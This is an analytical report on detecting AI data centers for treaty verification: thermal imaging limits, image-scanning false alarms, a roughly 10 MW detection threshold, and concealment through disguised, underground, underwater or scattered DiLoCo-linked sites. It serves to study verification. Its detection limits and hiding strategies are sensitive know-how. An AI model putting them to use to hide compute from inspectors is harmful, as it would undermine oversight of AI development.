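All surfaces give off infrared radiation, and warmer ones give off more. Thermal sensors measure this radiation, and software converts it into a temperature. The sensors work without sunlight, and night is usually the better time to look for waste heat, because by day the sun warms dark roofs and asphalt more than pale roofs and grass. Thick cloud blocks thermal sensors, as it does ordinary cameras.

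Most of the heat from computing hardware leaves a data center in a form that a satellite can barely detect. This limits infrared imaging, which Wasil and colleagues called particularly promising for detecting concealed data centers because the hardware produces so much heat.

Take a 100 MW data center with a cooling yard of 2,500 square meters, about 50 m on each side. Suppose that the ground around the yard is at 20°C and the surfaces of the cooling equipment are at 30°C. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, an ideal surface radiates

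power per square meter = 5.67 × 10^-8 × T^4

where T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15) and the result is in watts. This gives 419 watts per square meter at 20°C and 479 at 30°C. The difference is 60 watts, and over 2,500 square meters it comes to about 150 kilowatts. That is 0.15 percent of the site's 100 MW.

Nearly all the rest of the heat leaves in air or water vapor. Air-cooled equipment could remove 100 MW by warming about 10 metric tons of air per second by 10°C. Cooling towers could do it by evaporating about 40 liters of water per second. To image the ground, thermal satellites use wavelengths that pass easily through air, so the warm air rising from the fans hardly shows in their images.

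The temperature of the yard is therefore a poor measure of the site's power. If the operator runs the fans faster, the surfaces get cooler while the chips draw as much power as before. Wind also cools the surfaces, and bare metal looks colder to a thermal sensor than it is because it radiates weakly. A 50 MW site with slow fans could easily look warmer than a 100 MW site with fast ones.

Finding out whether the site is running is much easier. Equipment that has been off for a day will be close to the temperature of its surroundings, so a yard 10 degrees warmer than the ground around it in the middle of the night is strong evidence that something there is operating.

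### Why resolution matters for heat

The American Landsat 8 and 9 satellites have thermal pixels 100 m wide. According to *Urban Heat MiniCubes* (2026), which describes a dataset for studying heat in cities, each satellite passes over the same place every 16 days, so together they cover it every 8 days.

One Landsat pixel covers 10,000 square meters, so the cooling yard in the example fills a quarter of it. The pixel averages the warm yard with the cooler ground around it, which makes it 2.5 degrees warmer than it would be without the yard. If the yard lies where four pixels meet, each is only about 0.6 degrees warmer.

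*HeatMat* (2026), a study that simulated surface temperatures in cities, gives Landsat's accuracy as about 3 degrees, which is more than the warming in either case. The yard could still be detectable, because an analyst could compare its pixel with its neighbors or with older images of the same place. Much of the error may affect neighboring pixels equally, and when the researchers compared their simulation of Detroit with a Landsat image, the absolute temperatures differed but the pattern of warm and cool areas was very similar. However, a new parking lot or a darker roof could also easily produce a difference of 2.5 degrees.

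HotSat-2, a satellite operated by the London company SatVu, has a resolution of up to 3.5 m, at which the same yard fills about 200 pixels. Most of those pixels contain only the yard, so the full 10-degree difference should be visible. An analyst can also match the shape of the warm area to rows of chillers in an ordinary image, which rules out many innocent explanations.

### What the tests have shown

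SatVu launched HotSat-2 on March 30, 2026. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported the start of commercial service in late June. The first images from HotSat-3 followed in December, according to SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026).

SatVu released the best-known thermal image of a computing site from space as a picture of activity inside a major American data center. It said heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* identifies the site as a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas, and says the image came from HotSat-1, an earlier satellite whose camera later failed.

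A cryptocurrency mine is a fair stand-in for an AI data center in that both are full of chips that turn electricity into heat around the clock. But many mines cool their chips by blowing outside air through the building, which can warm different surfaces from the ones at an AI site. The Rockdale mine is also very large. SatVu did not name the operator, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* puts the power use of Riot's mine in the town at about 700 MW, enough for at least 470,000 H100s by the rule of thumb. The image is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work at a site with 10,000.

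SatVu does not appear to have published a comparison between the image and the operator's records of which machines were on, so the claim about active and dormant areas is plausible but untested. The image shows only the outer surfaces of the site, so any conclusion about the machines inside is an inference.

SatVu's marketing page *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* says thermal images can reveal that a site has started operating days or weeks before any public announcement. This is believable, because a company may switch on its cooling long before it issues a press release. The page also says the monitoring works around the clock "regardless of weather", but this can't be true of thermal images when thick cloud covers the site.

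One or two satellites also cannot watch a site continuously. According to DataCentreNews UK, SatVu says a future group of satellites could photograph a place up to 20 times a day. That would still leave more than an hour between images on average.

The published HotSat-2 results described by Seraphim, a venture investor, concern oil refining and liquefied natural gas. In Cuba, thermal images reportedly showed that a refinery was processing domestic crude oil 48 hours before anyone acknowledged it publicly. Refineries are easier targets than data centers because their furnaces and flares are hundreds of degrees hotter than a chiller. In May 2026, Krawec still listed thermal imaging of working data centers as a subject for future research, although according to the guide, HotSat-2 would probably show useful details of buildings and equipment.

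Aircraft have so far provided better evidence than satellites, as in SynMax's drone flights over Virginia and the thermal pictures of xAI's turbines in Memphis. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal drone images to determine when a data center is operating and identify its cooling and power equipment. Drones fly low enough to show individual machines, and turbine exhaust is very hot, so these cases don't establish what a satellite could see at 3.5 m resolution.

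If a host has declared a site closed, one clear thermal image of warm chillers at night is good reason to ask for an explanation. A cool image is weaker evidence that the site is idle, because the chips may have been off only for maintenance, or the site may use cooling towers whose surfaces stay close to air temperature. An inspector would need a series of cool images, taken at irregular times, before treating the site as closed.

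## Searching for sites that nobody has declared

Finding an undeclared data center can mean searching a whole country, whereas an analyst who knows a site's address can buy one sharp image and start counting fans. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometers. At $15 per square kilometer, the low end of commercial prices, imaging all of it once would cost about $144 million. An analyst who spent one minute on each square kilometer would need 80 years of full-time work to review the images.

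A government could pay for the images and hire 80 analysts, so neither number rules out a search. But it would have to repeat the work as new buildings went up, and a minute isn't long to tell a data center from a factory in a crowded industrial district. Free Sentinel-2 images would save money, but they are too coarse. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 2,000 square meters of floor area. A building of that size fills 20 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image, which is enough to see a roof but not the cooling equipment next to it.

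Inspectors can reduce the work of searching in two ways. They can use leads, such as permits, news reports, power lines and purchases, to choose which places to photograph. Or they can have a program scan the images and pass the suspicious ones to a person.

### Following leads

Epoch AI learns of the AI data centers in its database mainly from company announcements, news outlets, other databases and social media posts. For example, it first heard about Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*.

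A lead like that often gives only a city or county, and the analysts then search the area by eye. In Mississippi, they knew only that some of the sites were in Madison County. They looked over a large part of the county in Google Earth and found a big patch of freshly cleared land with buildings that could have been data centers. They confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. This worked because Amazon builds to a standard design, so the same comparison could not confirm a secret site with a design of its own.

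Sometimes the analysts find a site they weren't looking for. While searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of Meta's Prometheus data center, they came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft site. This is the closest example in Epoch AI's account to finding a data center without a lead, although a lead had brought the analysts to the park.

When images aren't enough, Epoch AI searches for documents. American data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the application may include the address, the number of buildings and even blueprints. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes a similar effort by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. Cleanview found more than 500 planned data centers even though the United States has no public list of them and developers often work for as long as they can through obscure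 holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC.

That is encouraging for anyone trying to find data centers that companies keep secret. It is weaker evidence that secret government sites can be found, because a government that wanted to hide a data center could keep the permits off the internet.

Power lines are harder to hide. *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data* (2026) tested how much the grid alone reveals. The researchers grouped known American data centers into hexagons of roughly 1,800 square kilometers and made a high and a low estimate of the average power drawn by the data centers in each. They labeled a hexagon "hyperscale" if the high estimate was at least 20 MW, and "non-hyperscale" if the low estimate was 5 MW or less. They then trained a program on these clear cases, using only data on nearby transmission lines, substations, power plants and generating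 capacity. The final classification had 40 hyperscale hexagons, 151 non-hyperscale ones and 3 that remained uncertain.

So large data centers seem to sit in recognizably different parts of the grid from small ones. But every hexagon in the study already contained a data center, so the study didn't test whether the program could distinguish one from an aluminum smelter, which also needs heavy power lines. Even a correct answer would leave the inspector with 1,800 square kilometers to search.

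Data on chip purchases reveals who owns the chips more readily than where they are. Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips partly from what Nvidia and financial analysts disclose about Nvidia's customers. About half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips in 2023–2025 came from Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For China, Epoch AI relies on reported sales of the chips Nvidia made for that market. It does not explicitly model the number of smuggled chips, which are probably the most likely to end up in an undeclared site.

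*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, named after anti-money-laundering rules, proposes searching procurement and financial records for rogue data centers. Its author mentions acquaintances in Ukraine who connected an AI tool to the government's procurement website to estimate the country's computing capacity. A tool like this could find what public bodies buy openly, but a secret program would presumably buy through someone else.

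### How much Epoch AI has found

Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025 with a little over a dozen sites. It estimated that they held 15 percent of the AI computing that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By July 2026 the list had more than 60 sites and about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing, as Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 86 sites and 44 percent for mid-September. On November 18 there were 96 sites, 76 operating and 20 under construction, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*. Epoch AI's latest estimate, dated December 3, is 46 percent.

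The missing 54 percent depends on how much work Epoch AI has done and which sites it includes, so it does not measure how well data centers can hide. The share it covers tripled in about a year because Epoch AI put in more work, not because satellites improved that much. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, began mostly with the United States, and, with some exceptions, leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. Many of the missing chips are probably at sites that are already known locally.

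The rising share doesn't show that a search would find undeclared sites either, because nearly all the leads came from companies that announced their projects, filed for permits or attracted reporters. Epoch AI warns that some data centers will be too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power.

The estimate of coverage is also very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval runs from 30 to 79 percent, so the sites outside the database could hold from 21 to 70 percent of the world's AI computing. An inspector could not use an estimate this imprecise to tell whether a country's declaration omitted a site with 1 percent of the world total.

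China is harder to search, and Epoch AI has made a start there. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of the country's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. Satellite images showed data centers replacing demolished villages. But the sign that much of the campus was for AI came from Huawei's own documentation, which describes servers designed for training and running large models and would not be available for an undeclared site.

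### Scanning images by machine

People first label pictures of data centers and of other buildings. An image-scanning program learns from these examples to score each new picture by how much it resembles a data center, and analysts look at everything above a chosen cutoff. Lowering the cutoff catches more data centers but also flags more other buildings.

Researchers have searched this way for other structures. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) mapped commercial solar farms and onshore wind turbines worldwide in satellite images from the second quarter of 2024, with construction dates going back to late 2017. The training labels came from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers edit. Solar farms and wind turbines are distinctive, but the researchers still added a second program to filter out false positives. They checked the result by comparing each country's total capacity with official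 statistics.

Data centers are harder targets than solar farms in almost every respect. The important part of a data center is under a roof, whereas a solar farm is entirely visible from above. There are also fewer data centers to learn from. In 2023, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, though that is probably an undercount. There are also no official statistics to check a map of secret sites against. The closest substitute is the number of chips that factories have produced.

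The main public test on data centers appears to be Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program detected every data center above 10 MW in its test and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW and included a university cluster among the smallest. They conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW but might miss smaller ones.

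With only four sites, a program that could catch half of all data centers below 10 MW would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. None of the four was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test can't show where in that range detection starts to fail.

How much the perfect score above 10 MW shows depends just as much on the number of sites, which Koopmanschap and Barten don't give. If there were 20, a program that misses as many as 14 percent of large data centers could plausibly have found all 20. With 100 sites, that figure would fall to 3 percent.

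They don't give a false alarm rate either. A detection rate means little without one, because a program that flagged every building in the country would also detect every data center.

Krawec argues nearly the opposite in a guide for the Federation of American Scientists, writing that satellite imagery is "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch" because new images are harder to get than archived ones and a finished data center changes very little. The first problem mainly affects researchers who have to buy their images, and a government with its own satellites would mostly avoid it. The second matters less to a program that recognizes cooling equipment than to an analyst watching for construction. Clymer tested whether a program can recognize a data center in a picture, which neither of Krawec's reasons addresses.

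Still, recognizing a data center in a picture of one is much easier than finding one among millions of pictures of other things. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis, and elsewhere they say satellites are most useful as a first filter that other evidence should back up. The test supports about that much, so "reliably" is too strong.

### Why false alarms swamp a national search

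An example shows the difficulty. Suppose a country has 5 million large buildings, 20 of which are hidden AI data centers. A program detects 95 percent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the other buildings, which would be an excellent result in most image-recognition tests.

hidden sites caught = 20 × 0.95 = 19

false alarms = 4,999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 5,000

Only 1 in 264 of the inspector's roughly 5,019 flagged buildings is a hidden data center. For at least half of the flagged buildings to be real sites, the program could wrongly flag no more than about 1 building in 260,000.

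If a recent sharp image of each flagged building costs $1,000 and takes an analyst 20 minutes to check, checking all 5,019 would cost about $5 million and take one person about ten months. A government could easily afford that, but it could not ask for 5,019 inspections, because no host would agree to them.

If the second look keeps 95 percent of the real sites and 1 percent of the false alarms, the list shrinks to 18 hidden data centers and 50 other buildings, which is short enough to investigate one by one. But this works only if the second look relies on different evidence from the first. If the program mistook a chemical plant's cooling towers for a data center's, an analyst looking at a sharper picture of the same towers may well make the same mistake.

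Very sharp images can provide extra evidence. For example, Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* uses colored smears on one building's cooling fans as evidence that the building is operating. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each color.

The Iranian hotel foundation that looked like the start of a reactor was one false alarm, in a country that many nuclear experts watch closely. A national scan for data centers could produce thousands of false alarms at once, and most would get a few minutes of one person's attention.

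Testers could measure a program's false alarm rate before anyone relied on it, but they would need many images. To show with 95 percent confidence that the program wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of buildings, they would have to run it on about 3,000 ordinary buildings with no false alarms. To show a rate below 1 in 260,000, they would need nearly 800,000 buildings. The buildings would also have to be in the country under inspection, since a program trained on American warehouses may misjudge Chinese ones.

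Even a correctly detected data center may not be used for AI. Many data centers above 10 MW do ordinary computing, and cryptocurrency mines can look similar. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. An inspector can cross the declared AI sites off the list but then has to determine which of the remaining sites are used for AI.

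*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes a program trained to do this kind of sorting, using what owners had disclosed about their data centers' infrastructure. Few owners say that a site is for AI, and a site may still be for AI if its owner doesn't say so. The researchers therefore had confirmed examples of AI sites but none of non-AI sites. They used the results to pick out likelier candidates, not as a definite answer. The program also relied on written disclosures, which an inspector looking at the roof of an unidentified building would not have.

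### Why the limit is near 10 MW

Clymer's four misses are weak evidence for a limit at 10 MW, but there is also a physical reason to expect a limit near that size. Data centers are distinguishable from the air mostly by their cooling equipment, and small ones use the same equipment as ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compared typical cooling at three sizes of data center with a 2018 survey of American commercial buildings.

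| Power | H100-equivalents, at 1 kilowatt each | Typical cooling | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of smaller ones |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, with 19% of all floor space |
| 0.1 MW | 100 | Small air-conditioning units with outdoor condensers | Packaged units: 43% of buildings, with 58% of all floor space |

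A 10 MW data center needs far more cooling than an ordinary building of the same size. In a 2,000-square-meter building, it produces 5,000 watts of heat per square meter, while an ordinary office needs very roughly 100 watts of cooling per square meter. A row of tall cooling towers next to such a small building should therefore stand out.

At 1 MW, the chips give off just as much heat per square meter, but the equipment outside is a few air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 0.1 MW, the whole data center fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and its condensers look like those behind a shop.

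The argument for a 10 MW limit depends on the size of the cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a 10 MW site has tall towers standing on the ground, whereas some commercial buildings have small ones on the roof. The limit doesn't follow from the survey figures alone, because towers are about as common on the smaller buildings (3 percent) as central chillers are on all buildings (3 percent).

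Even that difference may be smaller than it sounds, since a single fan the size of those at Google's Omaha site could cool a 10 MW data center.

Cost also affects the type of cooling. Cooling towers tend to make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, but operators can use something else, and OpenAI's enormous Stargate site in Abilene has air-cooled chillers. The limit is therefore gradual. As sites get smaller, their cooling stops looking unusual for the building somewhere between 10 and 1 MW. All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the equipment.

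Whether a limit near 10 MW is good enough depends on the agreement's threshold, and the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set very different ones. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would prohibit clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at the 8-bit speed that Epoch AI uses. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues (2025), would set the ceiling at 10^19, or about 5,000 H100s. Both H100 counts would double if the proposals mean 16-bit operations.

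*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes monitoring any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s need about 23 kilowatts and fit in two servers. Satellites could help enforce Aguirre's ceiling and might help enforce Miotti's, but they would not help find a single cluster just above the 16-H100 threshold.

### More computing below the same limit each year

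The limit is in megawatts because satellites detect cooling, and cooling depends on power. Chips become more efficient every year, so a site just below 10 MW can do more and more computing.

The sites that Epoch AI tracks show how much computing 10 MW can support in 2026. The table divides each site's estimated computing by its IT power.

| Site | Thousands of H100-equivalents | IT power | H100-equivalents in 10 MW |
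|---|---|---|---|
| A site with only H100s | – | – | 6,900 |
| Amazon, New Carlisle | 818 | 1,037 MW | 7,900 |
| CoreWeave, Chester | 88 | 82 MW | 10,700 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Atlanta | 769 | 636 MW | 12,100 |
| OpenAI Stargate, Abilene | 1,019 | 824 MW | 12,400 |
| Google, Pryor (North) | 637 | 368 MW | 17,300 |

The figures for the largest sites are estimates from Epoch AI, and the one for the Pryor site's power is taken from AIAIAI.FYI, which reproduces it. Several of the sites mix older and newer chips, so a hidden data center with only the newest chips could do better than the average of a site that has grown over several years.

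Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* lists 20,000 H100-equivalents on 16 MW of IT power. A similar site a little over half as large would fall below 10 MW and still hold more than 10,000 H100-equivalents.

How quickly the figure will rise is less certain. If Epoch AI's trend of 26% more computing per watt each year continues, a 10 MW site that holds 12,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 could hold 24,000 in 2029.

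The record-breaking sites suggest faster growth in computing per megawatt. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing at a single site has doubled every 7 months and the record for power every 10 months. Computing has therefore grown about 3.3 times a year and power about 2.3 times, so computing per megawatt has grown about 1.43 times a year. At that rate the 10 MW site would hold about 35,000 in 2029. This higher rate is probably less reliable, because it is based on barely two years of data and the records have passed between companies with different chips.

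To keep catching every site with more than 12,000 H100-equivalents, an inspector would have to detect sites as small as 5 MW by 2029, or 3.4 MW at the faster rate. Nobody has shown that satellites can do this, and Clymer's program missed the one site of about that size.

This growth matters only if hidden sites keep receiving new chips. An agreement that steered all new chips into monitored sites would prevent that. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that developers also keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing, a trend that would continue even under such an agreement. The agreement may therefore have to lower its thresholds over time, to levels that correspond to smaller and smaller buildings.

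A site's computing per megawatt also depends on which chips the host uses. Huawei's are less efficient than Nvidia's because American export controls have held the company back. Cottier and Bye estimate that the Horinger campus has up to 286 MW of IT power for AI, about 30 percent as much as Colossus 2, but only about 7 percent as much computing. If both figures describe the same stage of construction, Horinger has about a quarter as much computing per megawatt, and a 10 MW site with similar chips would hold fewer than 3,000 H100-equivalents. An inspector who assumed the site used such chips could underestimate its computing by a factor of four if it held smuggled Nvidia chips instead.

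## Disguised, underground, underwater and scattered sites

The 10 MW limit on what satellites can find is for data centers that nobody is trying to hide, but a state breaking an agreement would try to hide its own. It could disguise the building, but the chips would still turn all their electricity into heat, and the state would still have to bring in equipment and people.

Researchers have considered four possibilities: a data center inside an ordinary industrial building, one underground, one on the seabed, and many small ones that train a model together.

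### Inside an ordinary industrial building

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) suggests that an industrial building would be an easier place to hide a data center than a site underground or underwater. Factories receive equipment and workers every day, so neither would attract attention. Satellites can recognize a data center most easily during construction, but there would be little construction to see, and none outside if the building already exists. The chip delivery would also be easy to miss, because 10,000 H100s fit in 1,250 servers.

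Satellites have a better chance of detecting a site once the chips are running. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could hide the difference between cooling for AI chips and cooling for other equipment, but this is their untested judgment. The site would still have to release its heat, and a thermal satellite image might show warm surfaces at night. But steelworks and chemical plants are also warm at night, so the image would only show that the building uses a lot of energy.

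Electricity records have a similar weakness. A data center's demand is nearly constant, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals also draw power around the clock. The records are most useful when combined with images, because there is no obvious reason for a building that looks like a warehouse to draw 10 MW at night. An inspector would need the local utility's cooperation to see the records, which would not cover a site that generated its own power.

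An inspector could also check whether a factory makes anything. Smelting a metric ton of aluminum takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours, so a real smelter drawing 100 MW would ship about 170 tons a day and take in even more raw material. An inspector would have reason to visit a supposed smelter with almost no freight traffic. This test is weaker for factories with small, valuable products, and establishing how much traffic is normal takes many images.

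Iraq's secret nuclear program shows that searches for disguised sites can fail badly. According to Baker, Iraq ran it in buildings next to declared facilities that international inspectors were visiting. The inspection system's designers had assumed that national intelligence agencies would find secret facilities and report them. The agencies didn't, and the program was discovered only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

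Satellites are much better now, so the same program might not survive as long today. But environmental sampling, one of the main improvements in nuclear inspection since then, has no equivalent for AI. Samples can contain traces of uranium, whereas chips leave no chemical trace of what they were used for. Evidence of a disguised data center would more likely come from someone who worked there or from records of where the chips went.

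### Underground

Digging is harder to disguise than refitting a factory. According to NTI's *Commercial Satellite Imagery*, builders of large underground plants normally use cut-and-cover, in which they dig a pit, put up the building inside it and cover it with earth. Iran built its underground centrifuge hall at Natanz this way. Until the roof is on, a satellite can photograph the whole layout.

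Tunneling into a mountain keeps the hall hidden throughout construction, but the excavated rock has to be removed. A hall with 2,000 square meters of floor, about what 10,000 H100s need, and a 6-meter ceiling displaces 12,000 cubic meters of rock. Broken rock takes up about 50% more space, so even without the rock from the access tunnels, the pile would cover a soccer field to a depth of about 2.5 meters. A pile that size is easily visible from space, but it looks much like the waste from a mine or a road tunnel.

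The best public example of monitoring an underground site by satellite is Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex 2 kilometers south of Natanz. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares six years of radar and optical images. In radar images, undisturbed desert looks dark, while walls and graded roads look bright. CSIS analysts could follow workers building roads, reinforcing the tunnel entrances and removing waste rock. They concluded that work had probably moved from digging to construction inside the mountain. Defense One (2021) reported that another group had used AI software to count construction workers at the site and saw their numbers change with the excavation.

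None of this evidence shows what is inside the mountain. Israeli intelligence reportedly said that Iran had moved uranium centrifuges there in the fall of 2025, and CSIS could neither confirm nor refute the claim. An inspector would have the same difficulty checking a suspicion that a truck had carried chips into a tunnel. The depth of the tunnels is also uncertain, because published estimates of 80 to 100 meters are based on the amount of waste rock, which would be the same whether the tunnels ran level, upward or downward.

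Movements between tunnels at the same site are also hard to rule out. After the June 2025 war, international inspectors had no access to Iran's enriched uranium and had to rely on satellite images. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) says such images "can only show so much". The inspectors judged that the uranium had not left its three sites, but it could have been moved within them.

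Satellites have a mixed record of catching the digging itself. Three Iranian sites give some idea of the delays:

| Site | Work began | Public learned of it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fordow | Around 2006 | 2009 | Iran disclosed it after Western intelligence had found it |
| Pickaxe Mountain | 2020 | 2020 | Iran announced it, and images showed the tunnel entrances by December |
| Behjatabad | December 2025, from images | By November 2026 | Analysts described it from satellite images |

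The dates for Fordow come from Asia Times. Satellites may have helped to find Fordow, but intelligence agencies also have informants and intercepted messages. Iran gave analysts a large hint about Pickaxe Mountain when it promised to rebuild a damaged workshop "in the heart of the mountains" near Natanz. *Iran Is Moving Key Facility at Nuclear Site Underground, Satellite Images Show* (Koettl, 2020) later described two tunnel entrances on either side of a ridge.

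Behjatabad is the best test of how well satellites work alone. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) described the site as previously unidentified, although building work had been visible for about 11 months. A new road appeared in January 2026, one tunnel in April and another around June. By late November there were at least four tunnel entrances, several checkpoints and a perimeter wall. Analysts still don't know what the site is for. One analyst thinks it may be a missile base, while the Institute for Science and International Security says a nuclear purpose "cannot be ruled out".

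These cases can't give a detection rate, because tunnels that nobody has found are missing from the record. Iran is also one of the most closely watched countries, and Behjatabad lies midway between two of its main nuclear sites. A tunnel in a mining region of China would probably get less attention.

Unlike a missile base, a data center hidden underground produces a great deal of heat for as long as it runs. Rock conducts heat too slowly to absorb it for long, so the heat has to leave in air or water. Removing 10 MW with air that warms by 10°C takes about a metric ton of air per second, or more than 800 cubic meters. At 10 meters per second, that air needs openings totaling about 80 square meters. HotSat-2, a thermal satellite with 3.5-meter pixels, might show the surfaces around these openings as warm, but large mines also have big vents.

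Seismic sensors could help confirm a suspicion about a site by picking up vibrations from fans and compressors, which satellites can't detect. But Koopmanschap and Barten note that the sensors have to be near the site. Inspectors would therefore need to know where to look and, in most cases, have the host's permission.

### Underwater

An underwater data center is a set of sealed capsules on the seabed, cooled by seawater and connected to shore by a cable for power and data. Microsoft tested the idea off Scotland from 2018 to 2020 with a capsule of 864 servers that drew 240 kW. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial underwater data centers, including a partly submerged site near Shanghai that was drawing 2.3 MW in May 2026. Teague and colleagues studied whether a state could secretly train a leading AI model underwater with 100,000 H100-equivalents. They estimated that the site would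 need 150 to 200 MW, as much power as 600 to 800 of Microsoft's capsules.

Heat is unlikely to reveal such a site. The water flowing past absorbs it, and the temperature rise is roughly

temperature rise = heat / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)

Take a 150 MW site 300 m wide in a calm lake, where the water moves at only 0.005 meters per second and mixes down to 35 m. A cubic meter of fresh water takes 4.18 million joules to warm by 1°C, so the rise is

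150,000,000 / (4,180,000 × 0.005 × 300 × 35) = 0.68°C

In summer, when only the top 10 m may mix, the rise would be about 2.4°C. The rise is usually much smaller in the sea. A tightly packed 200 MW site would warm the water by only about 0.3°C in a current of 0.17 meters per second, and Teague and colleagues say coastal currents are usually well above that speed. Sea temperatures vary by 0.3 to 0.5°C even in the less variable ocean basins, so a satellite is unlikely to detect the site except in shallow, calm water.

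Researchers have used satellites to track warm water from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant for up to 100 km, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and releases the water at the surface. HotSat-2's sharper images don't solve the problem, because the satellite lacks the pair of infrared channels that satellites with much coarser images use to correct sea temperatures for moisture in the air.

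The estimate may somewhat understate an inspector's chance of detecting the heat. It assumes that the heat spreads evenly, but some patches of water could be warmer than others. It also compares the temperature rise with natural variation, which an inspector could partly average out by combining many images of the same place. That method is untested for such small differences.

Underwater microphones might do slightly better than thermal images. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the power supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that a microphone could detect the hum from about 5 to 20 km away, though the loudness they assume could be off by 15 decibels either way. A country's territorial waters extend 22 km from its coast, so the microphones would probably have to be inside them. Ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at these frequencies. An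 underwater drone with sonar could confirm what was there, but an inspector would probably need an agreement that expressly allowed this.

An underwater data center is much easier to detect during construction than once it is finished. Its capsules need pressure-resistant hulls, which perhaps 20 to 30 shipyards in the world could make. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and only 20 to 30 of those may be able to handle the heavy power cables the site needs. Monitoring all 60 is a far smaller job than monitoring a country's warehouses. The ships carry transponders that broadcast their position, and radar satellites can find one that has turned its transponder off.

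Watching shipyards and cable-laying can still fail if a state laid its cable before the agreement began, or if the work looks like part of an ordinary commercial project. Shipyards may also become less useful to watch if companies start mass-producing capsules.

Maintenance would give inspectors more chances to detect a hidden site. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a site with 100,000 H100s would have about one every half hour. Staff often have to clean or reconnect optical links, though not every interruption requires a repair by hand. The operator of an underwater site would have to install many spares or regularly raise capsules, which satellites could see.

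Teague and colleagues conclude that only a well-funded state that cared more about secrecy than cost would build a data center on the seabed, and that sites on land are more likely. This seems right, because although a seabed site is harder to see once it is running, it is also much harder to build and repair without being seen. They still recommend that intelligence agencies monitor the technology.

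### Many small sites working together

Scattering chips across many small sites avoids the need to hide any one building particularly well. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that needs 100,000 H100s. Twenty sites with 5,000 each would have the same total, but each site would draw only about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes. A satellite search that found every data center above 10 MW would miss all twenty.

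Scher and Thiergart's argument depends on whether distant sites can train one model together at a tolerable cost. Normally, all the chips in a training run exchange their results at every step, which requires extremely fast connections. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the sites average their changes and continue from the result. Scher and Thiergart had no measured cost for the 20-site split, but said a state could easily afford it if it cost 30 percent more than training at one site.

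Research in 2025 and 2026 has strengthened the technical side of the argument. In simulations, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) found that training across two or eight data centers needed orders of magnitude less bandwidth than ordinary methods. The researchers also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The model did as well on standard tests as one trained at a single data center, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

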